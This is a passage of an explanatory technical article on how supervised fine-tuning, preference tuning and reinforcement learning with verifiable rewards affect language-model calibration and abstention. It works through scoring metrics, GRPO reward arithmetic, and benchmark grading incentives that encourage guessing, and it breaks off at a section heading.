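# How preference tuning and reasoning training affect a language model's calibration and willingness to abstain

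## Training stages, signals of uncertainty and how they are measured

A large language model produces text by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and then picking one of the likelier ones. It answers questions the same way, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one. *Calibration* is the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives a set of answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are right. *Abstention* means declining to give a definite answer, for example by saying "I don't know" or pointing out that the question lacks essential information. People and unsupervised software that act on a model's answers need these signals of uncertainty.

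Developers train a model in stages, and many researchers think the later stages damage calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that tuning on instructions and human feedback hurts calibration even where accuracy improves. Whether that holds depends a good deal on the training stage and on how one measures the model's confidence.

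### From base model to reasoning model

Training starts with next-token prediction. The model processes trillions of tokens of text and learns to give a high probability to the token that comes next. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. It may respond to a question with more questions, because in text such as exam papers one question often follows another.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same objective as pretraining but different text. The model is trained to predict, token by token, example responses to a collection of prompts, and so learns to answer in a similar way.

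In most recipes, preference tuning comes next and makes the model more likely to give responses that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several responses to the same prompt, a separate reward model is trained to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to write responses that the reward model scores highly. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the standard pipeline usually includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a reward model. According to *WildTrace* (2026), it trains the language model on pairs of responses to give the preferred response a higher likelihood than the rejected one.

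Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preferences with an automatic check. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it as RLHF with a rule-based verifier in place of the learned reward model. The verifier checks whether the final number matches the answer key, and the reward is usually 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm, samples a group of responses to one question and scores each relative to the group. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the score as A = (r − m) / σ, where r is the response's reward, m the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation. If two of eight responses are right, m is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each right response gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training makes the right ones more likely. A response that says "I don't know" fails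 the check too, so it gets the same −0.58 as a wrong answer.

Reasoning training makes a model write out long reasoning before it answers. Developers do this through reinforcement learning or imitation. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reasoning and receives a reward when the check finds its final answer correct. In imitation, often called distillation, developers use supervised fine-tuning to train the model on reasoning that another model wrote, without any reward. People call both kinds of model "reasoning models", which makes it easy to mistake the effects of imitation for those of reinforcement learning.

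Researchers can study every training stage of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers released the data and intermediate checkpoints. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected material. From that base, the developers trained a reasoning version, Think, by SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. They also trained Instruct, which answers directly, and RL-Zero, which applies RLVR directly to the base model. In its SFT stage, Think learned to imitate about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while its reinforcement learning stage used about 105,000 prompts (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*).

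Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The imitation stage of Think removed 62% of the base model's diversity. DPO removed another 4 points, and reinforcement learning restored 4. RL-Zero, which had no imitation stage, kept 93%. Diversity is different from calibration, but a model whose samples are all alike will appear confident when confidence is measured by how often the samples agree. Whether a model is trained by imitation or reward can therefore affect this measure.

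Training stages can overlap in content, and their order varies between models. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into midtraining, so the Olmo 3 "base" model has already seen some of what the later stages teach. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), the developers of Apertus 1.5 8B ran reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a final alignment stage.

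### Four signals of uncertainty

A model might be asked, "In what year did Hans Christian Ørsted discover that an electric current deflects a compass needle?" It gives the correct answer, "1820", but has little confidence in it. An observer can look for this uncertainty in four places (the numbers here are invented).

- *Token-probability confidence* comes from the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of its answer. If it writes "18" with probability 0.9 and then "20" with probability 0.6, the whole answer has probability 0.54. Some researchers take the geometric mean instead, so as not to penalise long answers, and would report 0.73.
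- *Stated confidence* is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. It might write "95%".
- *Sampling agreement* is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. Asked 20 times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, the model might say 1820 eleven times, 1819 six times and 1821 three times, which makes 55%.
- *Abstention* is a yes-or-no signal: the model names a year or it declines to.

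This imaginary model's uncertainty appears in its token probabilities and its samples, but a user of a chat window can't see it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that users and automated agents of real systems also get only the generated text, so they rely on stated confidence and behaviour, while token probabilities are useful to people with access to the model's output distribution.

In real models, token probabilities and stated confidence can differ widely in calibration. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, measured both on the same questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam with ten options. The tuned model Llama-3.2-3B got 23% right. Its token-probability confidence was off by an average of 8.5 percentage points and its stated confidence by 62.5, measured as expected calibration error (defined below). All five of their main models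 stated confidence higher than their accuracy on this exam. On easier benchmarks, the difference between the two signals was positive in some cases and negative in others, so the failure seems specific to questions that the model mostly gets wrong.

Stated confidence can also be a better signal than agreement between samples. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked models from two families 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones about 95% of the time, compared with 77% and 79% for agreement with three further samples. Agreement did worse because the models sometimes repeated their mistakes. On four of one model's nine errors, every sample agreed with the wrong answer. Nine errors are very little evidence, but the explanation is plausible, since a model that has learned a popular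 misconception will repeat it every time.

A model's decisions to abstain can also disagree with its stated confidence. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for a confidence from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of the 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. They also offered the models a bet on the same questions, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. If a model has probability p of being right, answering scores p − 2(1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is above two thirds. A model with 90% confidence should therefore always answer, but the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated 90 or more.

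Even a single signal can vary with context. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The answers had a mean token score of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. In eight of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the change of context reversed whether token probability or stated confidence was better calibrated. The shift was weaker in base models, which complicates comparing a base model with its tuned version under one prompt. Long reasoning also makes token probability harder to interpret. Once a model has written a page that ends "so the year must be 1820", the next-token probability of "1820" will usually be close to 1 even if the reasoning was weak, so an observer has to sample new reasoning to detect the uncertainty.

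### Missing knowledge, unanswerable questions and refusals

The Ørsted question has an answer, and a model that declines it does so because it lacks the knowledge. Other questions have no answer as posed. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, give the example of an owner whose dog has a prescription of 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give her, without mentioning what the dog weighs. No amount of veterinary knowledge settles that. Their benchmark sorts such cases into six scenarios:

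- questions to which nobody has an agreed answer;
- questions that rest on a false premise;
- questions whose answer depends on personal viewpoint;
- questions whose context omits a needed fact, like the dog's weight;
- questions whose intent is unclear;
- "stale" questions about events after the model's training.

Stale questions differ from the others because anyone with a recent newspaper could answer them, so they test whether a model recognises the limits of its own knowledge.

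Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend abstention when the question is ambiguous, and document retrieval or further training when the model lacks knowledge. The distinction also matters for measurement. Measuring calibration requires marking every answer right or wrong, and "100 mg" can't be marked without the dog's weight. Sampling agreement may not help either, because the answers will agree perfectly if they all rest on the same unstated assumption that the dog weighs 20 kilograms. A model could therefore have excellent calibration on trivia and still never detect that a question is missing a fact.

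A model can refuse on safety grounds without being uncertain. It may know how to make a nerve agent, for example, but decline to explain because its developers trained it to. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), counts such refusals as abstention, along with abstentions due to unanswerable questions or missing knowledge. Kirichenko and colleagues set aside refusals over safety, policy and copyright and concentrate on questions that have no definite answer. The narrower definition is better suited to studying lost uncertainty. Preference tuning often aims at safe behaviour, so a combined count could rise as the model refused more topics, even if it became less willing to say "I don't know".

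### Measures of calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual summary. One sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. Accuracy is 75% in the 90% bin, a gap of 0.15, and 60% in the 60% bin, a gap of zero. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. Brom (2026) stresses in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that calibration is a property of groups of answers and gives no guarantee about any single one.

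Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on choices that papers do not always report, such as the number of bins and the method for turning token probabilities into a confidence. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can use the raw probability of the letter "B", or divide it by the total probability of all the valid letters. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that this choice alone changed ECE by 0.149 on average, and in the most extreme case from 0.891 to 0.066.

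The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the example, a right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one 0.36. The total over 100 answers is 22.2, so the score is 0.222. Unlike ECE, the Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, which means that a forecaster minimises the expected score only by reporting the true probability.

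AUROC instead measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The example has 69 right and 31 wrong answers, which form 2,139 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 720 pairs and ties in 1,059, so AUROC is (720 + 529.5) / 2,139, or about 0.58.

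If a model states 100% confidence in every answer, its ECE and Brier score both equal its error rate. All its answers fall into one ECE bin, where the gap between confidence and accuracy is the share of wrong answers. The Brier score is the same because it averages 0 for each right answer and 1 for each wrong one. If further training raises the model's accuracy from 60% to 90%, both measures fall from 0.40 to 0.10. A results table will then show a large gain in calibration, although the stated confidence is still useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. AUROC reveals this problem. Every right answer has the same confidence as every wrong one, so AUROC stays at 0.5 whatever the accuracy.

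| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example (90% and 60% confidence) | 69% | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.58 |
| Always 100% confident | 69% | 0.31 | 0.310 | 0.50 |
| Always 100% confident | 95% | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.50 |
| Always 69% confident | 69% | 0.00 | 0.214 | 0.50 |

The always-certain model with 95% accuracy scores better than the worked example on both ECE and Brier score, as does a model that states its overall accuracy, 69%, every time. The worked example ranks first only on AUROC, but it is the only one of the four whose confidence helps a user decide which answers to check.

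*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. In their work on reinforcement learning, Ma and colleagues note that ECE "may decrease trivially as accuracy improves", and they add a variant that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This variant isolates overconfidence but has the same problem. An always-certain model puts all its answers in one bin, where it is overconfident, so the variant equals ECE and also falls as accuracy improves.

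Ghosh and colleagues show in real data that a signal can have a low ECE because it stays near the average accuracy. On 842 questions with all their signals available, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037 after calibration, compared with 0.070 for sampling agreement. But stated confidence mostly stayed near the models' overall accuracy of 28%. Sampling agreement was twice as good on *resolution*, the part of the Brier score that measures how well a signal sorts answers into groups of differing accuracy. It also had the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171.

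AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model that adds ten percentage points to all of them keeps the same AUROC even if its calibration gets worse. To show that training has damaged calibration, a paper needs to report ECE or the Brier score together with AUROC and accuracy.

### Measures of abstention

*Abstention recall* is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. *Abstention precision* is the share of the model's abstentions that were called for. Suppose a test has 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions, and a model abstains on 60 of the unanswerable ones and 20 of the answerable ones. Recall is 60/100, or 0.60, and precision is 60/80, or 0.75. A model that abstained on everything would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.50, so recall alone can make a model that abstains too often look better than it is. Kirichenko and colleagues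 report mainly recall because, they say, precision was generally high among the models they tested.

Papers define recall differently. The formula in Wen and colleagues' survey also includes wrong answers to answerable questions in the denominator, as cases where the model should have abstained. If the model above got 30 of the answerable questions wrong, its recall by that formula would be 60/130, or 0.46. This stricter formula mixes missing knowledge with unanswerable questions. It also gives a higher recall when a model becomes more accurate without abstaining any better, much as ECE falls when the always-certain model becomes more accurate.

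Measuring abstention also requires a rule for what counts, since a reply may hedge, answer half the question or ask for missing information. Kirichenko and colleagues used another language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as the judge, and it was 88% accurate on a hand-labelled sample. Because roughly one judgement in eight is wrong, a difference of a few points between two models is weak evidence that one abstains more than the other. The judge is normally given only the final answer. When it was also given the reasoning, it detected more expressions of uncertainty there, in models that still gave a definite final answer.

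## Why next-token prediction yields calibration and reward training need not

A base model's probabilities are often well calibrated, even though nobody asks it how sure it is during pretraining. The usual explanation starts with the loss function. For each token of training text, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. This *cross-entropy* loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, so a model minimises its expected loss only by giving the true probabilities.

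Suppose a sentence in the training text continues with "1820" 70% of the time and with "1819" 30% of the time. A model's average cross-entropy loss is lowest, at 0.61, when it gives the two years those same probabilities. If it gives "1820" 90%, the average loss rises to 0.76, because the loss is much larger whenever the text continues with "1819". At 100% the average loss is infinite. Now suppose the model receives one point whenever the year it writes matches the text. If it writes "1820" with probability p, its average reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p. This is highest at p = 1, so training on this reward favours a model that always writes "1820".

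Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a short calculation that extends the point to whole texts. Take the set T of all texts whose probability under the model exceeds some threshold. Multiply those probabilities by a factor s and rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. The loss becomes

constant − P(T) log s + log(1 + (s − 1) M(T)),

where P(T) is the share of real text that falls in T and M(T) is the share of the model's own output that does. At s = 1 the slope is M(T) − P(T). If the model produces its favourite texts too often, the slope is positive, and a slightly smaller s would lower the loss. A model that training has brought to a local minimum therefore has M(T) = P(T), provided the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

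This form of calibration is weak and doesn't require knowledge, since even a model that gives every possible text the same probability satisfies it. Kalai and colleagues also prove that calibrated base models must make errors. In a simplified setting with arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. A model that answered "I don't know" for every birthday it couldn't have learned would avoid those errors, but its output would no longer match the distribution of the training text. Users therefore want some departure from the base model's calibration, and a drop in this kind of calibration after tuning isn't necessarily harmful.

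### From tokens to meanings

Users care whether an answer is right, however the model words it. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different token strings with the same meaning, so calibration over tokens doesn't obviously produce calibration over answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) try to explain when it does.

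They sample 50 responses to each question and group them by meaning. The model's confidence is the share of responses in the largest group, a form of sampling agreement. The model counts as accurate on the question if that group's answer is right.

Suppose a model is miscalibrated, so that when the largest group has a 70% share, it is right only 60% of the time. Reducing the probability of every response in the group on those questions would lower the cross-entropy loss. Nakkiran and colleagues consider all adjustments of this kind, which multiply the probability of each response in the largest group by exp(τ(c)) and then rescale. Here c is the group's share and τ is any function of it. They prove that a model is *locally loss-optimal*, meaning that no such adjustment lowers its loss, exactly when it is perfectly calibrated. This is because, as before, the slope of the loss at confidence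 c is c minus the accuracy at that confidence, which is zero only where the two are equal.

The rest of the explanation is partly conjecture. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that a model learns every easy-to-learn improvement during pretraining, but the proof they cite covers only a weaker, similar claim. They also have to explain when the adjustment is easy to learn, because it applies to whole responses while the model writes one token at a time. To make a "Paris" answer less likely, the model has to change its probabilities from the first token, which requires estimating how likely the finished response is to mean "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small additional circuit could compute the adjusted probabilities if such estimates were available at every token, but this doesn't show that training would lead a model to learn the adjustment.

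Nakkiran and colleagues therefore hypothesize that a base model will be calibrated on questions where it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. The model doesn't need to be able to tell which answer is right, but the questions must resemble its pretraining text. The researchers would not be surprised, for example, by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a test built from common human misconceptions.

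### Three predictions and over 650 evaluations

Nakkiran and colleagues derive three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Models trained with RLHF, DPO or RLVR need not be, because these methods don't minimise cross-entropy. Models that reason before answering need not be either, because on a hard problem a model can't predict its final answer until it has reasoned through the problem.

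They tested this in over 650 evaluations of base and tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets (GSM8K, at grade-school level, and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two factual ones (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Five examples in each prompt led the model to answer in a word or phrase, in a sentence or, for mathematics, after written reasoning.

Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they answered in a single word or a full sentence. This was true even of models with under a billion parameters, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy among these base models. Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, typically overconfident. Their miscalibration fits the theory but is a weak test of it, because Nakkiran and colleagues say only that they have no reason to expect calibration after reward training,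 so well-calibrated tuned models wouldn't have refuted them.

Their comparison of three models built on Mistral-7B is more informative, because it separates two stages of tuning. The base model and the SFT version were both better calibrated than the version trained with SFT and then DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. SFT uses cross-entropy and DPO does not, so the loss function is a natural explanation. However, the comparison covers only one model lineage, and the theory predicts good calibration after SFT only in a limited sense. Cross-entropy rewards a model for matching the distribution of its training examples. If those examples always give a definite answer, even to obscure questions, a model that imitates them perfectly will too.

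More surprisingly, base models were *under*confident when they reasoned through mathematics problems before answering. Suppose 30 of 50 reasoning attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 scatter over various wrong ones. Confidence in the most common answer is 60%, but that answer is right, and if this happens on nearly every problem, accuracy is close to 100%. The model could lower its loss by shifting probability toward its most common answer, but it would have to predict that answer before doing the reasoning. The same models were calibrated when they had to answer the same problems immediately, so the subject matter wasn't the cause.

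If a model is underconfident in this way, training that sharpens its distribution could at first improve its calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that tuned models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on the easier mathematics set and overconfident on the harder one.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed condition directly. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models and each of the three answer styles, they trained a small add-on to output immediately the answers that the model would have reached in that style. The original model was well calibrated where the add-on closely reproduced its answer distribution, and calibration error was high where the add-on failed to, mostly in the runs with written reasoning. These 15 combinations cover only one model family and one dataset, but the result supports the proposed mechanism more specifically than the general finding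 that base models are calibrated. The study does not examine stated confidence.

### What a penalised reward does to probabilities

In preference tuning, the training objective usually combines a reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write π₀(y) for the probability of response y under the starting model, π(y) for its probability under the tuned one, r(y) for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty. The objective is to maximise

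J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀. To find the best π, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the optimum is π = π*. The ideal tuned model multiplies each base probability by exp(r/β) and rescales.

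DPO also uses the rearranged formula. The term β log Z cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so developers can fit the difference in reward to people's choices without a separate reward model. DPO therefore has the same ideal solution when the preference data follow the assumed model of choice.

Suppose a base model gives "1820" 60% and "1819" 40%, the reward for "1820" is higher by 1, and β is 0.25. Tuning multiplies the odds of "1820" by exp(1/0.25) = exp(4), or about 54.6. The weights become 0.6 × 54.6 = 32.8 for "1820" and 0.4 for "1819", so the probability of "1820" rises to about 98.8%. If the reward had favoured "1819" by the same amount, that answer would have risen from 40% to 97.3%. The model gained no new evidence about Ørsted in either case. The factor applied to the odds depends only on the reward gap and β.

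Whether this harms calibration depends on how often the right answer gets the higher reward. Suppose a calibrated base model gives one answer 60% probability and another 40% on each of 100 questions, so that its more likely answer is right on 60 of them. If the reward model always scores the more likely answer higher, for example because it was trained on similar text, confidence rises to 98.8% while accuracy stays at 60%. The average cross-entropy loss rises from 0.67 to 1.77. If people had instead checked the facts and the right answer always got the higher reward, accuracy would have risen along with confidence.

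The formula also shows that a model can lose calibration and still rank its answers correctly. If the favoured answer always has the same reward advantage, its odds are multiplied by the same factor each time. A 60% answer becomes 98.8% and an 80% answer becomes 99.5%, so their order, and hence AUROC, does not change. If the reward advantage varies for reasons unrelated to truth, such as style, the order can change too, and then no fixed correction will restore it.

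### Rewards for correct answers

With a reward of 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the objective is the total probability of right responses. If two responses are both right, a model that writes each half the time and a model that always writes the same one earn the same maximum reward. Ma and colleagues' claim that any optimum puts all probability on a single right response is therefore too strong. But if a question has only one right answer, every optimum gives that answer 100% probability, however much the wording and reasoning vary.

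This sharpness does no harm on the training questions themselves, because a model at the optimum is certain and right. The model becomes overconfident when the sharpness carries over to questions it gets wrong. Ma and colleagues argue that a network's outputs change continuously with its input, so a question that closely resembles a training question will also produce a probability near 1 for some response. But correctness can change abruptly, since replacing one number in a mathematics problem may barely affect the network's internal state and still change the correct answer completely. The argument makes the carry-over plausible near the training questions, but it doesn't establish how far the effect extends. Ma and colleagues did measure rising confidence during RLVR.

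GRPO, the common RLVR algorithm described earlier, partly limits this effect. When seven of eight responses in a group are right, each right one gets a relative score of only +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. When all eight are right, every score is zero, so once the model reliably solves a problem, the reward itself doesn't push it from several right solutions toward a single one.

Ma and colleagues also claim that accuracy and calibration directly conflict. If a model is overconfident, and is more confident in its right responses than in its wrong ones, training that favours right responses raises its average confidence further. But they hold fixed the accuracy that confidence should match, and in practice accuracy rises too. If accuracy rises by five percentage points and confidence by two, overconfidence shrinks by three points. So their result doesn't imply that a model must lose calibration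 as it becomes more capable.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Reward training can produce good calibration if the reward is a proper score. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of random yes-or-no outcomes and rewarded them with the logarithm of the probability they had given to the actual outcome. In a synthetic test with 20 categories of question, each with its own true rate, the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and RLOO produced an expected calibration error of 0.005 or less, while a third algorithm, GRPO, produced an error of 0.24. GRPO pushed predictions to the highest value available, 99%, when the true rate was above one half, and to the lowest, 1%, when it was below.

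The cause was the division by the group's standard deviation. Without it, GRPO's calibration error fell to 0.002. Bereket and Leskovec then trained the language model Qwen3-4B to predict the results of real gene-editing experiments and found a similar pattern. Calibration error was 0.29 for standard GRPO and 0.04 or less for the other three methods. Accuracy was 67% or 68% for all four. AUROC was 0.69 for standard GRPO and 0.72 for the others, so standard GRPO was also somewhat worse at separating the outcomes.

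A small example shows how division does this. Suppose the true probability is 0.8 and a group contains the predictions 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If the event happens, the three rewards lie close together, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If it doesn't, the rewards are log 0.3, log 0.2 and log 0.1, which lie much further apart, with a standard deviation of 0.45. Dividing by these numbers makes the gain from a higher prediction about ten times as large when the event happens, but makes the penalty only about twice as large when it doesn't. The average relative scores are then:

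| Prediction | Without division | With division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.00 | −0.78 |
| 0.8 (true value) | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| 0.9 | −0.02 | +0.70 |

Without division, training favours the true value. With it, training favours 0.9, and as the predictions move up the imbalance grows.

Division can also cause distortions other than overconfidence. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to questions with several possible outcomes. It found that, in large groups, division pushes the model toward a distorted distribution, in which each outcome's true probability is divided by the spread of rewards under that outcome and the results are rescaled. With the spreads in the example, the model would be pushed toward about 95% instead of 80%. Other spreads can flatten the distribution or move probability from one outcome to another. When Ye and colleagues trained a model to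 forecast real events, division again made the probabilities worse and left accuracy on the top outcome largely unchanged.

These findings apply less directly to RLVR on mathematics, where each question has a fixed right answer and the model doesn't report a probability. Division multiplies all the scores within a group by the same positive number, so right responses still gain and wrong ones still lose. It changes how much weight each question receives, which may affect confidence indirectly, but the mechanism in the table is absent. Ma and colleagues nevertheless cite Bereket and Leskovec as evidence that RLVR damages calibration.

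### Clipping

Another explanation is *clipping*, which keeps single updates small. GRPO compares each token's new probability with its probability when the response was sampled. Once the ratio moves outside a band, for instance 0.8 to 1.2, updates that would move it further in that direction have no effect. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, argue that this favours increases. Tokens in wrong responses stop losing probability at the lower limit, and the penalty for diverging from the starting model raises it again. Tokens in correct responses keep gaining probability, and since every token of a response gets the same score, repeated gains concentrate probability on whatever the model happened to sample.

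The asymmetry is less clear than this account suggests. Clipping also stops upward pushes, at a ratio of 1.2, and the penalty pulls both raised and lowered probabilities back. Zhou and colleagues found confidence near 100% on both right and wrong responses after training a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but that run doesn't separate the effect of clipping from those of the reward and the rest of the algorithm. In their synthetic test, Bereket and Leskovec tried clipping bands of 0.2 and 0.001 on either side of 1, and calibration hardly changed. Their reward was a proper score, so clipping might still matter with a right-or-wrong reward, but it evidently doesn't cause overconfidence by itself.

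### Grading and the incentive to guess

A model can have perfectly calibrated probabilities and still answer every question, so calibration does not determine whether it abstains. Kalai and colleagues explain why a model would guess instead of abstaining by comparing it to a student taking an exam. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, which is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero.

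Now let a wrong answer cost λ points. Answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if

p > λ / (1 + λ).

With λ = 3, the threshold is 75%. Answering gains a model an average of 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points if it is 80% likely to be right, but at 70% the average is 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2 points, so the model should abstain. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. The usual RLVR reward corresponds to λ = 0, although researchers have also tried training with rewards that give credit for abstaining.

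Kalai and colleagues direct their argument mainly at benchmarks. They reviewed ten influential ones and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining; the tenth gave partial credit at most. In a later version, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The last three columns apply different penalties to their results:

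| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 0.21 | −0.56 | −2.10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 0.16 | −0.05 | −0.46 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini, although it made almost four times as many errors. A penalty of 0.09 per error would reverse the order. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower score on the ordinary test was due to its abstentions rather than a lack of knowledge.

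Kalai and colleagues propose stating a test's penalty for wrong answers in the prompt. In February 2026 they tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but still answered too often given their accuracy. At penalties equivalent to λ = 3 and λ = 9, all four had negative scores, so each would have done better by never answering.

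### Objections to the grading argument

The arithmetic is sound, but benchmarks don't train models. OpenAI's accompanying article, *Why language models hallucinate*, concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Kalai and colleagues argue that the effect is indirect, because developers choose data, architectures and algorithms that raise benchmark scores. That is plausible, but they don't measure how much of any model's guessing comes from these choices. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini, which declined most SimpleQA questions even though this lowered its accuracy, and that is a counterexample to a strong version of the claim. The argument applies more directly to RLVR, where the grade is the training signal.

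The argument is also limited to whether a model answers, and doesn't cover how confident it says it is. A model could guess at every question and add "I'm about 20% sure", and a grader that checks only the answer would still give it full credit for each correct guess. Right-or-wrong grading therefore removes any reason to abstain, but it neither rewards nor punishes accurate stated confidence. If training makes stated confidence less accurate, the cause must be something else, such as human preferences for assertive responses or a general shift toward definite answers.

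The proof also assumes that every question has some right answer other than an abstention, so it covers questions whose answers the model doesn't know but not unanswerable ones, such as the question about the dog's prednisone dose. If a grader gives credit for pointing out that the dog's weight is missing, right-or-wrong grading encourages the response the user needs. The incentive to guess can affect such questions only if a model trained on answerable questions generalises the habit of always answering.

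### From an optimum to a trained model

These arguments all describe the best possible model under some objective, but actual training may produce a model far from that optimum. In the 60/40 example, a reward gap of 0.1 instead of 1 raises the probability of the favoured answer to only 69%. Developers rarely publish the reward gaps and penalty strengths of their systems, so the formula gives the direction of the change but not its size.

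Learning from samples also weakens some incentives. A model that earns nothing for abstaining has an incentive to guess at an unknown birthday, since a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. But in GRPO with groups of eight, random guesses will include a correct one in only about 2% of groups. In the rest, every response gets the same reward whether it guesses or abstains, so the model learns nothing from the question. The pressure to guess is much stronger on questions the model has a fair chance of getting right, and whether it spreads to hopeless ones depends on how the network generalises. Finding out requires experiments that change the reward and then test the model on questions unlike those in its training, because analysing the reward is not enough.

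## Comparisons of base models with their tuned versions

Asking a base model and its tuned version the same questions is the most direct way to find out how tuning affects calibration. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, reports an early comparison of this kind. The base models, the largest with 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when they only had to choose the letter of an option listed in the prompt. Models tuned with RLHF, tested as a "quick experiment", appeared badly miscalibrated, but adjusting a single number, the temperature, removed most of the calibration error on three tests.

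### What a temperature can repair

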